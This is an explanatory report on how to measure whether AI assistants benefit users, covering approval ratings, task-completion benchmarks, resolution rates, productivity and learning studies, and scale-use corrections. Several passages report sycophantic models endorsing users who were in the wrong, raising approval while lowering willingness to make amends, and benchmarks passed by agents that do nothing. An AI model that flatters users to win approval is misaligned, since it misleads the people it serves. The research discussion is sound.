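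Claude models graded 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on a four-level scale from none to severe. In a check against human graders, over 95% of the model's grades were within one level of the human's. Severe reality distortion potential appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential for each of the other two forms was rarer, but appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. Moderate or severe potential of any form appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software development.

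Sharma and colleagues compared these grades with user approval by applying the same method to over 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than the baseline for all rated conversations. This was true of all three forms. The pattern was also similar across subject areas, so it does not arise merely because people rate personal conversations more highly.

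The researchers also looked for signs that a distortion had already happened. Approval was again above the baseline when a user had come to believe something false, but well below it when a user had made a judgement or taken an action that was not really their own, because the signs of this often included regret. For example, some people who had sent messages drafted by Claude said afterwards that the words had not been theirs. People rated the conversation lower once they saw that something had gone wrong, but people who hold a false belief don't realize that it is false.

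These are correlations, and Sharma and colleagues point out several limits. Each thumbs-up or thumbs-down rated the whole conversation, not just the reply that caused concern. Nobody knows how the same people would have rated a different reply. People who leave ratings may differ from other users, and the grading models make mistakes.

The high ratings may also reflect what the researchers call "a robust human desire to defer". They don't regard deference as harmful in itself, since people reasonably defer to doctors and other advisers. Two of the three forms depend on the user delegating something, so the flagged group will include many people who asked for a verdict or a script and got one. Some of them would endorse that choice on reflection, and a desire theorist would have little reason to call it a harm. The study can't separate these people from those who would later regret it.

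Ratings also affect training through preference models, which learn from people's choices to predict which reply they would prefer. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 artificial prompts that invited disempowering replies, sampled up to 32 replies to each, and kept the one that the model scored highest. Choosing from more replies did not substantially change the share that were disempowering. The model did not show the strong preference for disempowering replies that users' thumbs ratings alone would suggest, but it didn't strongly favour the alternatives either.

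### What people approve of and what happens afterwards

Experiments can show whether a reply that people like also changes what they think or do. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often 11 language models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. The models did so 48% more often than human advisers across everyday requests for advice. They also sided with the writer in 51% of online forum posts whose readers had agreed that the writer was in the wrong.

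The researchers then asked 800 people to recall a real conflict and discuss it with a chatbot for eight rounds, randomly assigning some of them a sycophantic model. Those with the sycophantic model were 25% more convinced that they were in the right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship, for instance by apologising. They also trusted the model more and were more inclined to use it again. According to the preprint that Cheng, Lee and colleagues released in 2025 under the same title, this group rated the sycophantic model's replies 9% higher in quality. On seven-point scales, their rating of the chatbot was about half a point higher and their willingness to repair the relationship about half a point lower.

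In two further experiments, 1,605 people read a single reply about an imagined dispute. Sycophantic replies reduced willingness to make amends by 28% in one experiment and 21% in the other. The effect did not depend on whether the reply sounded warm or mechanical, or on whether people believed a human had written it. It was stronger among people who thought the adviser was objective, so a high rating for objectivity could accompany greater harm.

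Cheng and colleagues measured intentions straight after the conversation, not whether anyone later apologised. Making amends is also not always good for the person who does it. In the imagined disputes, forum readers had already judged the person to be in the wrong, so the extra confidence was misplaced, at least by their standard. In the real conflicts, the researchers had only the participant's version, and some people may have been right not to apologise. The experiments show that approval can rise while people become less willing to reconsider their own part in a conflict, but they don't measure how much worse off anyone was as a result.

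Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues did measure a later outcome in *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025). They randomly assigned 2,302 people in Britain to different 20-minute conversations with GPT-4o. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. Everyone rated the conversation immediately afterwards and answered questions about their wellbeing again two to three weeks later.

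People who had discussed a problem had no better wellbeing at the follow-up than people who had chatted about hobbies, although 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice. People followed high-stakes advice more than 60% of the time. Following advice seems to show stronger approval than a thumbs-up, because it takes effort.

This doesn't mean that the advice was useless, since both groups talked to a chatbot and the study did not compare advice with no conversation. The study covered one session, the researchers filtered out harmful replies, and participants themselves reported whether they had followed the advice. Some of the advice they reported following may also have had little to do with their problems, since 59.5% of the hobby group said they had followed advice too.

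Discussing a problem also briefly lowered people's wellbeing. The difference later disappeared, but a survey at the end of the session could have made the advice look harmful. An early measure can therefore be wrong in either direction, and a useful but difficult conversation may score worse than a pleasant one.

In one comparison, people were more likely to follow GPT-4o's advice if it had access to their personal details (77.7%, against 73.6% if it did not), and they also reported higher wellbeing at the follow-up.

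### When approval is good evidence

OpenAI still regards thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. Users can often see that a program crashes, a translation leaves out a paragraph, or a picture shows the wrong number of people. In these cases, low approval is a good reason to look for a fault. High approval is also more informative when the user was able to check the result.

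One reason for the low ratios for technical help and images may be that errors there are easier to spot than in a conversation about someone's feelings, where there may be no agreed right answer. A company can learn more from approval by comparing two versions of its model on the same checkable task than by comparing praise for coding with praise for companionship.

Even then, approval depends on how many faults people notice as well as on how many there are. If users complain about every fault that they notice and nothing else, then

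share of complaints = share of faulty replies × share of faults noticed

Suppose 10% of one model's replies are faulty and users notice 90% of the faults. They will complain about 9% of its replies. Another model gives faulty replies 20% of the time, but words them so confidently that users notice only 30% of the faults. They will complain about 6% of its replies, so it gets a higher satisfaction score even though its replies are faulty twice as often.

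Users notice some faults in personal advice. *Tailored to you* (2026), on the effects of personalising language models, cites an experiment that varied how well an AI system justified its moral advice. People seldom adopted the advice when the justification was bad. However, they may not notice when a persuasive argument supports the wrong course of action.

A company can also ask someone other than the user to judge the advice. In *When AI Gives Advice*, experts compared the most popular advice from the forum site Reddit with advice from language models, in two studies with 210 participants. They ranked the models higher for effectiveness, for warmth, and for whether they would seek advice from the same source again. GPT-4o beat the newer GPT-5 on every measure except sycophancy. The chatbot is not flattering these outside judges, so they have one less reason to approve of a bad reply. But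 they know less about the user's situation, and they too judge the advice before anyone has tried it.

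## What does a task-completion score record?

Flattery should affect a task-completion score less than a satisfaction score, since an airline's agent either changed the booking or did not. But a fixed rule, a judge model or the user still has to decide what counts as done, and the user's report may be a "thanks" or just the lack of a further question.

### A refund that passes

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, built a popular test of customer service agents around a fixed rule. A language model plays a customer of a shop or an airline. The agent talks to this customer, looks up and changes records in a database, and must follow the company's written policy. When the conversation ends, a program computes

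score = database match × required information

where each factor is either 0 or 1. The first is 1 only if the final database is identical to the correct one, and the second only if the agent's messages contain certain details, such as a price. The researchers wrote each customer's instructions so that only one outcome would be correct.

In one task the customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The shop allows only one return or exchange per delivered order. She prefers whichever option saves her more money, but wants to hear both amounts. The agent scores 1 if it returns the bottle for a refund to her credit card, changes nothing else, and mentions the figures 54.04 and 41.64. The instructions add that Davis is "in debt and sad today, but very brief".

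The simulated customer's debt and sadness can change how she writes, but the score doesn't record them. An agent that arranges the refund in two messages scores 1, and so does one that asks for the order number four times and quotes two wrong amounts before the right one. If a real customer failed twice and succeeded on the third attempt, a log scored this way would contain two failures and a success, without linking them to the same refund. The goal also comes from the instructions, so an agent that immediately cancels a real traveller's flight on request would count as completing the task, even if the traveller only asked because they misread the date.

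Yao and colleagues accept that an agent may score 1 without meeting even the company's standards, since it could issue the return without first getting the customer's confirmation. They chose this scoring rule because it is fast and objective, and *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) favours it for the same reason.

In 2024, GPT-4o completed about 61% of the shop tasks on a single attempt, but its chance of completing the same task on all eight of eight attempts was only about 25%. If every task had been equally hard, that chance would have been 0.61⁸, or about 2%. The failures must therefore have been concentrated on certain requests, and a customer who retried one of those would probably have failed again.

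An agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the shop tasks, according to *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025). In one airline task, a traveller asks for a refund on a ticket that may be non-refundable. If it is, the agent should refuse, which leaves the database unchanged. Ignoring the traveller also leaves it unchanged, so an idle agent passes. Researchers have since revised the benchmark, but *J-tau* (2026) reports that it still contains tasks that no agent can solve.

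A score of 0 also covers very different results. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reviewed logs from the airline tasks and found agents that used the wrong payment method or booked business class for someone who wanted the cheapest economy seat. Under the rule, a wrong purchase scores the same as an apology and no purchase, although only the wrong purchase leaves the customer with something to undo.

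### When no single outcome is correct

Fixed rules are little use for scoring replies to requests such as "should I see a doctor about this?", so developers often ask a judge model whether the reply did its job. In *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026), GPT-5.2 scored the output of two tools that advise patients on how urgently they need care, on the same 1-to-6 scale as human raters. It was stricter than clinicians overall. It agreed with them more when it was also given answers written by clinicians, most clearly on whether the recommendation was appropriate.

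A second judge, a Claude model, gave the two tools higher averages than the first did (4.51 and 3.71, against 4.15 and 3.64), but the two judges agreed on which tool was better on 11 of 12 dimensions. A company can therefore put more trust in a judge's comparison of two versions than in a claim that a certain share of replies were good enough. Both are based only on the text, so neither shows whether the patient went to hospital.

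### Counting the customers who leave

Many companies track containment, also called deflection, the share of customer service conversations that never reach a member of staff. The customer usually decides when a conversation ends, and customers who give up before reaching staff raise the containment rate.

A resolution rate is meant to be stricter. Intercom charges $0.99 for each resolution by Fin, its customer service agent, and publishes its definition of the term. A resolution is confirmed if the customer says after Fin's last answer that it helped, and assumed if the customer leaves without asking for anything more.

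Intercom says it counts a customer who is frustrated with an answer and leaves as an assumed resolution, for which the client pays. It has some safeguards. If Fin detects frustration, it passes the conversation to a person free of charge. A customer who never answers Fin's clarifying question counts as having abandoned the conversation, and Intercom cancels a resolution if the customer later returns to the same conversation for help. But if the client uses an optional setting that makes Fin collect information before handing over, a customer who asks for a person and then goes silent at that step still counts as resolved.

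Clients have found other gaps. On Intercom's forum, bosbeest (2025) complained that a case still counted as an assumed resolution when staff noticed a wrong answer and corrected it before the customer could ask for a person. *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel* (2026), a post by another forum user, raises the case of a customer who leaves the chat and gets in touch some other way. The published rule covers only customers who return to the same conversation.

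Suppose 100 customers use a support bot: 20 say thanks, 45 leave after an answer and 35 reach a person. If the first two groups count as resolved, the resolution rate is 65%. If 15 of the 45 gave up, the bot helped 50 customers. Now suppose the company makes its staff harder to reach, and 10 of the 35 who would have reached a person leave after an answer instead. The rate rises to 75%, although nobody has received any more help.

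Intercom's clients can see part of this because Intercom reports confirmed and assumed resolutions separately. Fin's *Resolution Rate vs. Deflection Rate* also warns that a conversation can be technically resolved and still be a poor experience.

Giving up on a bank's chatbot can hurt a customer financially. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Chatbots in Consumer Finance* (2023) draws on complaints made when most banks' chatbots were simple programs with preset answers. It describes "doom loops", in which a bot repeats unhelpful replies and offers no way to reach a person. One customer with a credit card payment due that day kept getting unhelpful replies from a virtual assistant and expected a late fee and a mark on their credit record. If that customer then closed the chat, the bank's containment rate went up, because the chat ended without being passed to staff.

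Another customer disputed a transaction through a bank's chat service and was told the money would be credited within 48 hours. It wasn't, because nobody had opened a dispute. A second agent made the same promise, again without result, and the customer was complaining to a third when they wrote to the CFPB. The agents may have been human. Because the first two chats ended with a promise, a company that assumes silence means success would probably have counted both as resolved, while a rule like τ-bench's would have counted both as failures because the database contained no dispute.

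The CFPB did not estimate how common such cases were, and the complaints come from people angry enough to write to a regulator. Current agents are far more capable, so fewer customers should need to give up, but the containment rate still doesn't measure how many give up.

### Time saved, and time that people think they saved

Programmers have an unusually good test of completion, because other developers review the code before a project accepts it. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), at the non-profit METR, tested whether AI saves time on such work in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. They recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks of about two hours each, and the researchers randomly allowed or barred AI for each task.

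The developers expected AI to cut their task time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers logged the time for each task as they finished it and usually recorded their screens, so the measured times and the overall impression both depend partly on the same people. A count of completed tasks would not have shown the delay or the developers' mistaken belief that AI had saved them time.

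The slowdown applies to the tools of early 2025. In a follow-up that began that August, METR (2026) collected over 800 tasks from 57 developers. The ten who had taken part in the first study took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the 47 newcomers took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more).

METR thinks the true gain is probably larger. Some developers refused to join because they did not want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed had held back tasks they did not want to do without it. One avoided submitting work that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. So the experiment missed many of the tasks on which AI helps most, and METR is redesigning it.

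People also misjudge how much time AI saves them on small tasks. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), participants expected AI to save them 55.7 seconds on simple tasks, but it saved 7.5. On the easiest versions, it slowed them by 10 seconds. *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026), an experiment with 1,237 people, found that participants were no faster with AI but felt they had put in less effort. If the work felt easier, that is a benefit that completion times don't measure.

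*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 600 scientists estimated that AI saves them nearly seven hours a week on average. That estimate required them to compare an ordinary week with an imagined one, and developers who had just logged their tasks got a similar comparison wrong by about 39 percentage points. The seven hours is therefore evidence of how much help scientists feel they get, and nobody has yet checked it against measured times. The scientists may still be right, since their work and tools differ from the developers', and any error could go in either direction. METR (2026) also surveyed technical workers, whose median estimate of the change in their speed was threefold. METR doubts the size of such estimates, and its own staff, who knew about the developers' error, gave the lowest estimates of how much AI had raised the value of their work.

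The scientists also reported spending substantial time on verifying AI output. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, found signs of this in the ChatGPT logs of 1,819 scientists, who asked for clarification, checking or revision after about a third of their requests. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, distinguishes a stopwatch view of time saved, which stops when the draft is finished, from a ledger view, which continues until someone has used the result. On the ledger view, some of the saving has only moved from writing to reading, or from the writer to whoever finds the mistake. Lijo's way of deciding whether a tool still pays comes down to

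breakeven cost of an error = time saved ÷ extra errors that escape

If a tool saves 30 minutes per report but lets through one more error in every ten reports, it saves five hours for each additional error. If a typical error takes up more than five hours of somebody's time, the tool loses more time than it saves, even if its user finishes work early every day.

### Homework that is finished but not learned

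For a student, finishing the exercise matters less than being able to do the next one alone. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) tested whether practice with AI helps pupils solve problems alone, in an autumn 2023 experiment with nearly a thousand pupils at a high school in Turkey. In each of four sessions, a teacher reviewed a maths topic, the pupils practised on set problems, and then they sat an exam on similar problems without help. Depending on their class, they practised with books and notes, a plain GPT-4 chatbot, or a version of the chatbot that had the teachers' solutions and instructions to give hints instead of answers.

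| Help during practice | Practice score (%) | Exam score (%) | Pupils' view of their exam, compared with the books group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 | – |
| Plain chatbot | 42.1 | 26.7 | No worse |
| Chatbot that gives hints | 64.5 | 31.7 | Better |

The plain chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%. The hinting version more than doubled practice scores and left exam scores about the same. Pupils with either version were too optimistic, so asking them would not have corrected the practice score. Bastani and colleagues think pupils used the plain chatbot as a crutch. Their most common message to it was "What is the answer?" Its answers were right only about half the time, but its mistakes do not seem to explain the lower exam scores.

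The exam came straight after the practice, so the experiment can't show what happens over a school year. In *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026) followed 26,811 secondary pupils in a Chinese county for up to 30 months. After pupils had used AI for six months, their homework scores were 18% higher and their average assignment took 45 minutes instead of 64, but their closed-book exam scores were 20% lower. The pupils chose when to start using AI, and the estimate assumes they would otherwise have progressed like pupils who never used it. The losses were mainly among the roughly 80% of users who finished suspiciously fast with high marks, while users who spent as long on homework as other pupils lost little.

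In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students with access to AI learned more than those without it in the same 35 minutes. They spent less of that time writing and more of it reading and searching. Finishing faster counts in a tool's favour when the task is a tax form, but it can be a warning sign when the task is an essay.

### A right answer that the user does not take away

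Medical advice helps only if someone uses it. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in the UK written scenarios about someone who falls ill at home. Participants had to name possible conditions and choose what to do, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and the rest used whatever they normally would, mostly a search engine or a trusted website.

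Given the whole scenario, the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. In conversation with participants, they mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of cases, depending on the model. The participants did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was worse than the group without a chatbot, and they were no better than that group at choosing what to do.

The first drop occurred partly because participants left out necessary information, as they did in the opening message of 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely. The second drop occurred when the model mentioned the right condition, often alongside wrong ones, but the participant did not pick it out. A judge model that looked for the right condition in the transcript would have passed about two thirds of these conversations, roughly twice the number in which the participant ended up with the right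 answer.

Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with simulated patients. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, more often than real people did, and their scores on a scenario did not predict how real users did on it. This is a reason for caution about τ-bench too, where a language model with a clear brief plays the customer.

The data are from August to October 2024, the models are now old, and the participants were not actually ill. Newer models may be better at drawing out the facts. But medical benchmarks still tend to start from a case that someone has already written up, unlike a real consultation. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls this difference the preformulation gap. Doctors close it by asking questions. In a classic study of 80 new outpatients, doctors' diagnoses, based on the referral letter and the patient's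 history, matched the final diagnosis for 66.

### Getting what one asked for

Still, task completion reflects what users ask for more closely than clicks or thumbs ratings do, and OpenAI has reason to put it first among its stated aims for ChatGPT. People who request a refund generally know what they want, and a company that second-guessed every request would be irritating and presumptuous. On a desire theory of welfare, doing what someone asked benefits them unless it conflicts with something they want more.

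How strongly a completed task suggests that the user benefited depends on the task. Someone who asks an agent to renew a parking permit wants the permit and would gain nothing from filling in the form. The council's records show whether the permit exists, so completion doesn't have to be inferred from the person no longer writing. The permit takes effect without anyone having to interpret an answer correctly, and someone will probably notice any mistake before it does much damage. When all these conditions hold and the person spent little time and effort, a completed task is good evidence that the agent did them some good.

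The benefit of a completed task depends on how the user could have done it without the agent. If they could have renewed a permit on a council's website in a minute, the agent has added very little. It has added much more for someone who can't use the website, but the log records each renewal as one completed task.

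## Do equal scores mean equal benefit?

Two people who renew their parking permits through the same agent may both rate it 4 out of 5 without having benefited equally. One may give almost everything a 4, while the other rarely goes above a 3. Even if they mean the same thing by a 4, the permit may be a small convenience for one, while the other has difficulty walking and can't get to work without it.

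### How an experience becomes a rating

A person's reporting function is the rule by which they turn an experience into a rating. Its simplest form is a straight line,

R = a + bW + error

where R is the rating and W is the person's welfare on the same scale. The term a is how far they push every rating up or down, and b is how much their rating moves when their welfare does. The error covers moods, slips and misread questions. It mostly averages out over thousands of users, but a and b do not if a whole group shares them.

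Suppose two groups of users both give an average rating of 4.0. In one group, ratings match welfare, so average welfare is also 4.0. People in the other group add a point to every rating out of politeness, so their average welfare is 3.0. A chart of satisfaction by group would show no gap.

An A/B test removes only part of this problem. Politeness inflates a group's ratings of both versions equally, so that offset (a) cancels out when the company compares them, but the amount that ratings rise per unit of welfare (b) still differs between groups. If an update improves everyone's welfare by 0.4, ratings rise by 0.4 in a group whose b is 1 and by 0.2 in a group whose b is 0.5. The company would conclude that the update had helped the second group half as much as the first.

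In *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023) looked for such differences among 3,358 American online workers. Participants rated their lives on sliders from 0 to 100 and also answered questions that should have the same answer for everyone, such as how dark a grey circle is. People who gave higher numbers to circles and other shapes also tended to rate their lives higher. The correlation was only 0.12, but the shapes have nothing to do with how someone's life is going. Scale use varied with age, income, education and employment, but also varied a great deal within each group. For example, people in full-time work gave higher numbers than others to items near the bottom of the scale but not to items near the top, which is what a higher a and a lower b would produce.

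Correcting for these habits barely changed how life satisfaction varied between demographic groups, but it changed several of the results for anxiety. A company therefore can't tell in advance whether a gap between two groups of its users will remain after the correction.

Reported wellbeing seems to rise roughly in a straight line with actual wellbeing. *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (2025) re-examined published estimates from wellbeing research and found that assuming a straight line seldom affects whether something appears to raise or lower reported wellbeing, but often affects how much it appears to matter relative to other things. Some people also use only a few numbers on the scale. Barrington-Leigh (2024) found that this habit varies with education and, to a lesser extent, with income, which helps explain why education had appeared to add little to life satisfaction, or even to reduce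 it.

In extreme cases, people in better health can report more illness than people in worse health. *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (King, Murray and colleagues, 2004) quotes an example from the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen. People in Kerala live longer than people anywhere else in India, yet they report the most illness. People in Bihar, where lives are short and medical care is poor, report the least. Americans report even more illness than Keralans, probably because people with schooling and access to doctors are better at recognising that they are ill. Similarly, users who know what a good answer looks like may give a chatbot lower ratings than users who don't.

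### Asking everyone to rate the same case

King and colleagues proposed a correction called anchoring vignettes, in which survey respondents rate themselves and then several imaginary people on the same scale. Because everyone rates the same imaginary people, differences in those ratings should reflect differences in how respondents use the scale.

One of their questions was how much say a person has in getting the government to address issues that interest them. All five imaginary people lack clean drinking water. Alison is at one end, with neighbours who are about to vote out the incumbent over the problem. Moses is at the other. He can't vote, thinks nobody in government cares, and "suffers in silence". The simplest correction replaces each respondent's rating with their place among these cases: 1 if they rate themselves below Moses, 2 if level with him, 3 if between Moses and the next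 case, and so on.

The researchers tried this in 2002 with 430 people in China and 551 in Mexico, where voters had recently removed the ruling party in a free election. In the raw ratings, the Chinese respondents reported having more say in government than the Mexican respondents did. The correction reversed the order, and 40% of the Chinese respondents had rated themselves below Moses. The samples came from only a few provinces, and no exact measure of political say exists to check the results against, but the corrected order agrees with what is known about the two countries.

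If ratings follow a straight line, two cases are enough to remove both a and b:

position = (own rating − rating of worse case) / (rating of better case − rating of worse case)

Suppose the two groups that both averaged 4.0 also rate written descriptions of two chatbot sessions, one mediocre and one good. The first group rates them 2 and 4, and the polite group rates them 3 and 5. Rescaling each group's average so that the mediocre session is 0 and the good session is 1 reveals a difference that the raw averages hid. The first group now scores (4 − 2)/(4 − 2), or 1, and the polite group scores (4 − 3)/(5 − 3), or 0.5.

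This works only under two assumptions. The first, response consistency, is that people use the scale the same way for themselves as for the imaginary cases. It fails if, for instance, people who feel inferior to the characters demand more of their own lives before saying they have "a lot of say". The second, vignette equivalence, is that everyone understands the described situation the same way, apart from random error. It fails if one group pictures influence through elections and another through personal connections. A description of a chatbot that corrects a user's grammar could also violate this assumption, because some readers would see the correction as a favour and others as an insult.

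Benjamin and colleagues report further doubts from the economist Angus Deaton, who suggested that respondents may differ in their sympathy for the character or fill in missing details from their own lives. In the Benjamin data, people's ratings of vignettes correlated with their ratings of their own lives at 0.39, much more strongly than their ratings of shapes did, and projection may explain part of the difference. Shapes avoid this problem but correct only for habits that apply to every kind of question, which accounted for about three fifths of the variation in scale use. *Slipping anchor?* proposes formal tests of both assumptions, and a company that adopted vignettes would need to run similar tests on its own users.

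### Clicks can mean different things too

Search engines seldom ask for ratings and instead infer satisfaction from behaviour, but satisfaction can also affect behaviour differently in different groups. In *Auditing Search Engines for Differential Satisfaction Across Demographics* (2017), Mehrotra, Sharma and colleagues examined this at Bing, using 32 million views of results pages by 4 million Americans over two weeks in February 2016. They compared four metrics: a model's estimate of how useful the search was, the share of queries that people reworded, the number of clicks on the results page, and the number of those clicks that led to a visit of more than 30 seconds.

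Older users had better scores than younger users on all four metrics, while men and women scored about the same. Neither result shows how satisfied each group was. Older people searched more often for a particular website, which is an easy request, and younger people made rare queries more often. Two people may also type the same words when one is starting to save for retirement and the other is about to retire. A slow reader may need more than 30 seconds to discover that a page is useless. A difference in behaviour between men and women could have hidden a real gap in their satisfaction.

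The researchers used three methods to separate satisfaction from these differences.

Context matching kept only searches for particular websites, and only where people from every group had typed the same query, seen the same results and settled on the same one. This left 1.2 million of the 32 million page views. Most of the variation between age groups disappeared.

Their second method, a multilevel model, kept a much wider range of queries. For the estimate of usefulness, it takes the form

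expected score = α + β × difficulty of the query

where α and β can differ for every combination of age, gender and topic. Older users still scored slightly higher, especially on hard queries. The model does not control for what people were trying to find, so this advantage need not be one of satisfaction.

Finally, the researchers estimated differences in satisfaction directly. They compared 2.7 billion pairs of page views, each pair for the same query, and judged one person more satisfied only when the gap in behaviour was too large for demographic habits to explain. Older users were judged more satisfied slightly more often than expected by chance. None of the three methods found a difference between men and women.

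Mehrotra and colleagues then applied the third method to a competing search engine, with data from an outside panel, and found the same small advantage for older users. Because the two companies had built their search engines independently, the researchers suspected that the pattern came from unmodelled differences between people. They called for new metrics that vary with demographics only when satisfaction does.

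The audit is reassuring mainly about popular queries, where most people find what they want anyway. The researchers also predicted users' age and gender from their search histories, and excluded anyone whose prediction did not match what they had stated. That probably removed some false entries, but also people who search differently from most others of their age and gender, and a search engine may serve these people worst.

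### People who rate a hard life highly

Ratings also depend on what a person has come to expect. In *The disability paradox*, Albrecht and Devlieger (1999) interviewed 153 people with disabilities, and 54.3% of those with moderate or serious disabilities described their quality of life as good or excellent. Outsiders tend to expect much less. Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues cite a comparison in which dialysis patients rated their quality of life at 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1, while healthy people guessed 0.39 for such patients.

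Disabled people report lower wellbeing on average than non-disabled people, though it is typically still good, according to the philosopher Avram Hiller's summary of his research review, *How Disability Affects Well-being* (Blog of the APA, 2025). He adds that wellbeing drops sharply after someone becomes disabled and then partly recovers. In a New Zealand study, *Life satisfaction 18 months and 10 years following spinal cord injury*, 67% of participants were satisfied with their lives at 18 months and 78% at 10 years. Wellbeing also varies greatly by condition. Adults with cerebral palsy or spina bifida report about as much wellbeing as non-disabled people, but in *Quality of life and subjective well-being comparison*, Chinese patients with spinal cord injuries were less satisfied than healthy people, and their most common answer was "slightly dissatisfied".

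On one reading, the high ratings are correct. People learn new skills and find other ways to do what they value, while outsiders focus on the loss and overlook the rest of life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Well-Being* (2026) quotes Connie Panzarino, who was mostly paralysed and needed an assistant to reposition her every 20 minutes. She also ran a psychotherapy practice, owned her home, made art, travelled and had a lover. We can see that her life contained a great deal without relying on how she felt about it.

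On the other reading, the ratings are too high. Someone who compares themselves with other patients may now give a 7 to a life they would once have given a 5, so that in the equation a has risen and W has not. In *Are they really that happy?*, Lacey, Fagerlin and colleagues (2008) devised a test for this kind of recalibration among people with chronic illness and ruled it out as an explanation of their ratings. But people may also stop wanting what they can't have, and philosophers call the resulting preferences adaptive. *Misimagining the Unimaginable* concludes that patients misreport how they feel and that healthy people mispredict how illness would make them feel.

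Better surveys could settle only part of this dispute, because the rest is about what welfare is. If a person stops minding something unpleasant, a hedonist will count that as a real improvement. If they replace a goal they can't reach with one they can, many desire theorists will do the same. Under an objective list theory, neither change counts as an improvement unless it brings the person more of the goods on the list, which may include happiness.

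The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes argues against dismissing disabled people's reports of their own well-being just because they have adapted to disability. Whether disability makes life worse is the question at issue, so a critic needs independent evidence that the reports are wrong. People also adapt to moving abroad or having children, and few would discount their reports of well-being for that reason. *Disability, rationality, and justice* adds that a preference may be a good guide to someone's own interests but a poor guide to just policy. A user may truthfully report being satisfied with an app that works badly with a screen reader, and the developers may still owe them a better one.

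Users may have low expectations because their alternatives are poor, in which case they may benefit a lot. Suppose one person has nobody else to ask, and a chatbot raises their welfare from 1 to 3. Another has a good doctor and a friend who is a lawyer, and the chatbot raises their welfare from 4 to 4.5. If both rate the chatbot 4, their equal scores don't show that the first person gained four times as much and is still worse off.

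### What a person can do with an answer

Even a perfect correction for differences in how people use rating scales would not show whether the same answer does two people the same good. The classic treatment of this problem is Sen's (1979) lecture *Equality of What?*, about what a society should equalise if it cares about equality.

An invented example illustrates his argument. Ann and Ben have 100 units of income to share. Ben's utility (his happiness or satisfaction) is the square root of his income. Ann has a disability and gets half as much utility as Ben from the same income. Three rules would divide the money as follows.

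| Rule | Ann's income | Ben's income | Ann's utility | Ben's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise total utility | 20 | 80 | 2.2 | 8.9 |
| Give equal resources | 50 | 50 | 3.5 | 7.1 |
| Equalise utility | 80 | 20 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

Maximising the total gives Ann less money than Ben because she gets less utility from it, so she is worse off both in income and in what she gets out of it. Sen adds that this doesn't happen with every disability, since some people who are badly off gain more than others from extra income. Equal resources, which is what the philosopher John Rawls's principle amounts to in this case, ignores her disability. Only the last rule gives her more than Ben.

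Suppose that Ann is naturally cheerful, which adds 3.5 to her utility whatever her income. With 50 units each, she and Ben are equally satisfied, so the last rule no longer gives her anything extra, even though she still can't get around town. Sen concludes that all three rules leave something out, and proposes looking at basic capabilities, meaning whether a person can do things such as move about, eat properly and take part in the life of the community. What people can do with their goods matters, as well as which goods they have and how they feel about them. The same goods enable some people to do more than others, depending on health, climate, location, working conditions and even body size.

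These rules have rough counterparts in product decisions. A company that ships whatever raises the average rating most will tend to improve its product for the people who are easiest to please. A company that gives everyone the same model equalises resources. One that works to close gaps in satisfaction between groups will overlook users who are cheerful despite unmet needs.

Conversion, meaning a person's ability to turn a resource into a benefit, also affects how much an individual answer helps. Suppose a chatbot correctly tells two people with the same worrying mole to see a dermatologist within a week. One has insurance and a flexible job. The other is paid by the hour, lives two bus rides from the clinic and can't afford the visit. Both say thanks, and a judge model would mark both replies as correct.

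Differences in conversion are hard to separate from differences in reporting. Let c be the rate at which a group turns better answers into welfare. If answers improve by Q, then

change in rating = b × c × Q

If one group has b = 1 and c = 0.5 and another has b = 0.5 and c = 1, both will raise their ratings by half of Q, but the second group will have benefited twice as much. From ratings alone, a company can learn only the product of b and c. Vignettes can help estimate b, but to learn c the company would have to find out what people managed to do with the answer.

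### Which capabilities count?

Sen acknowledged that his proposal has its own difficulties. Someone has to decide which capabilities count and how to weigh them, and he thought the weights would depend on the society. If one version of an assistant helps people manage their medicines and another helps them make friends, a capability measure can't rank the two until someone sets the weights.

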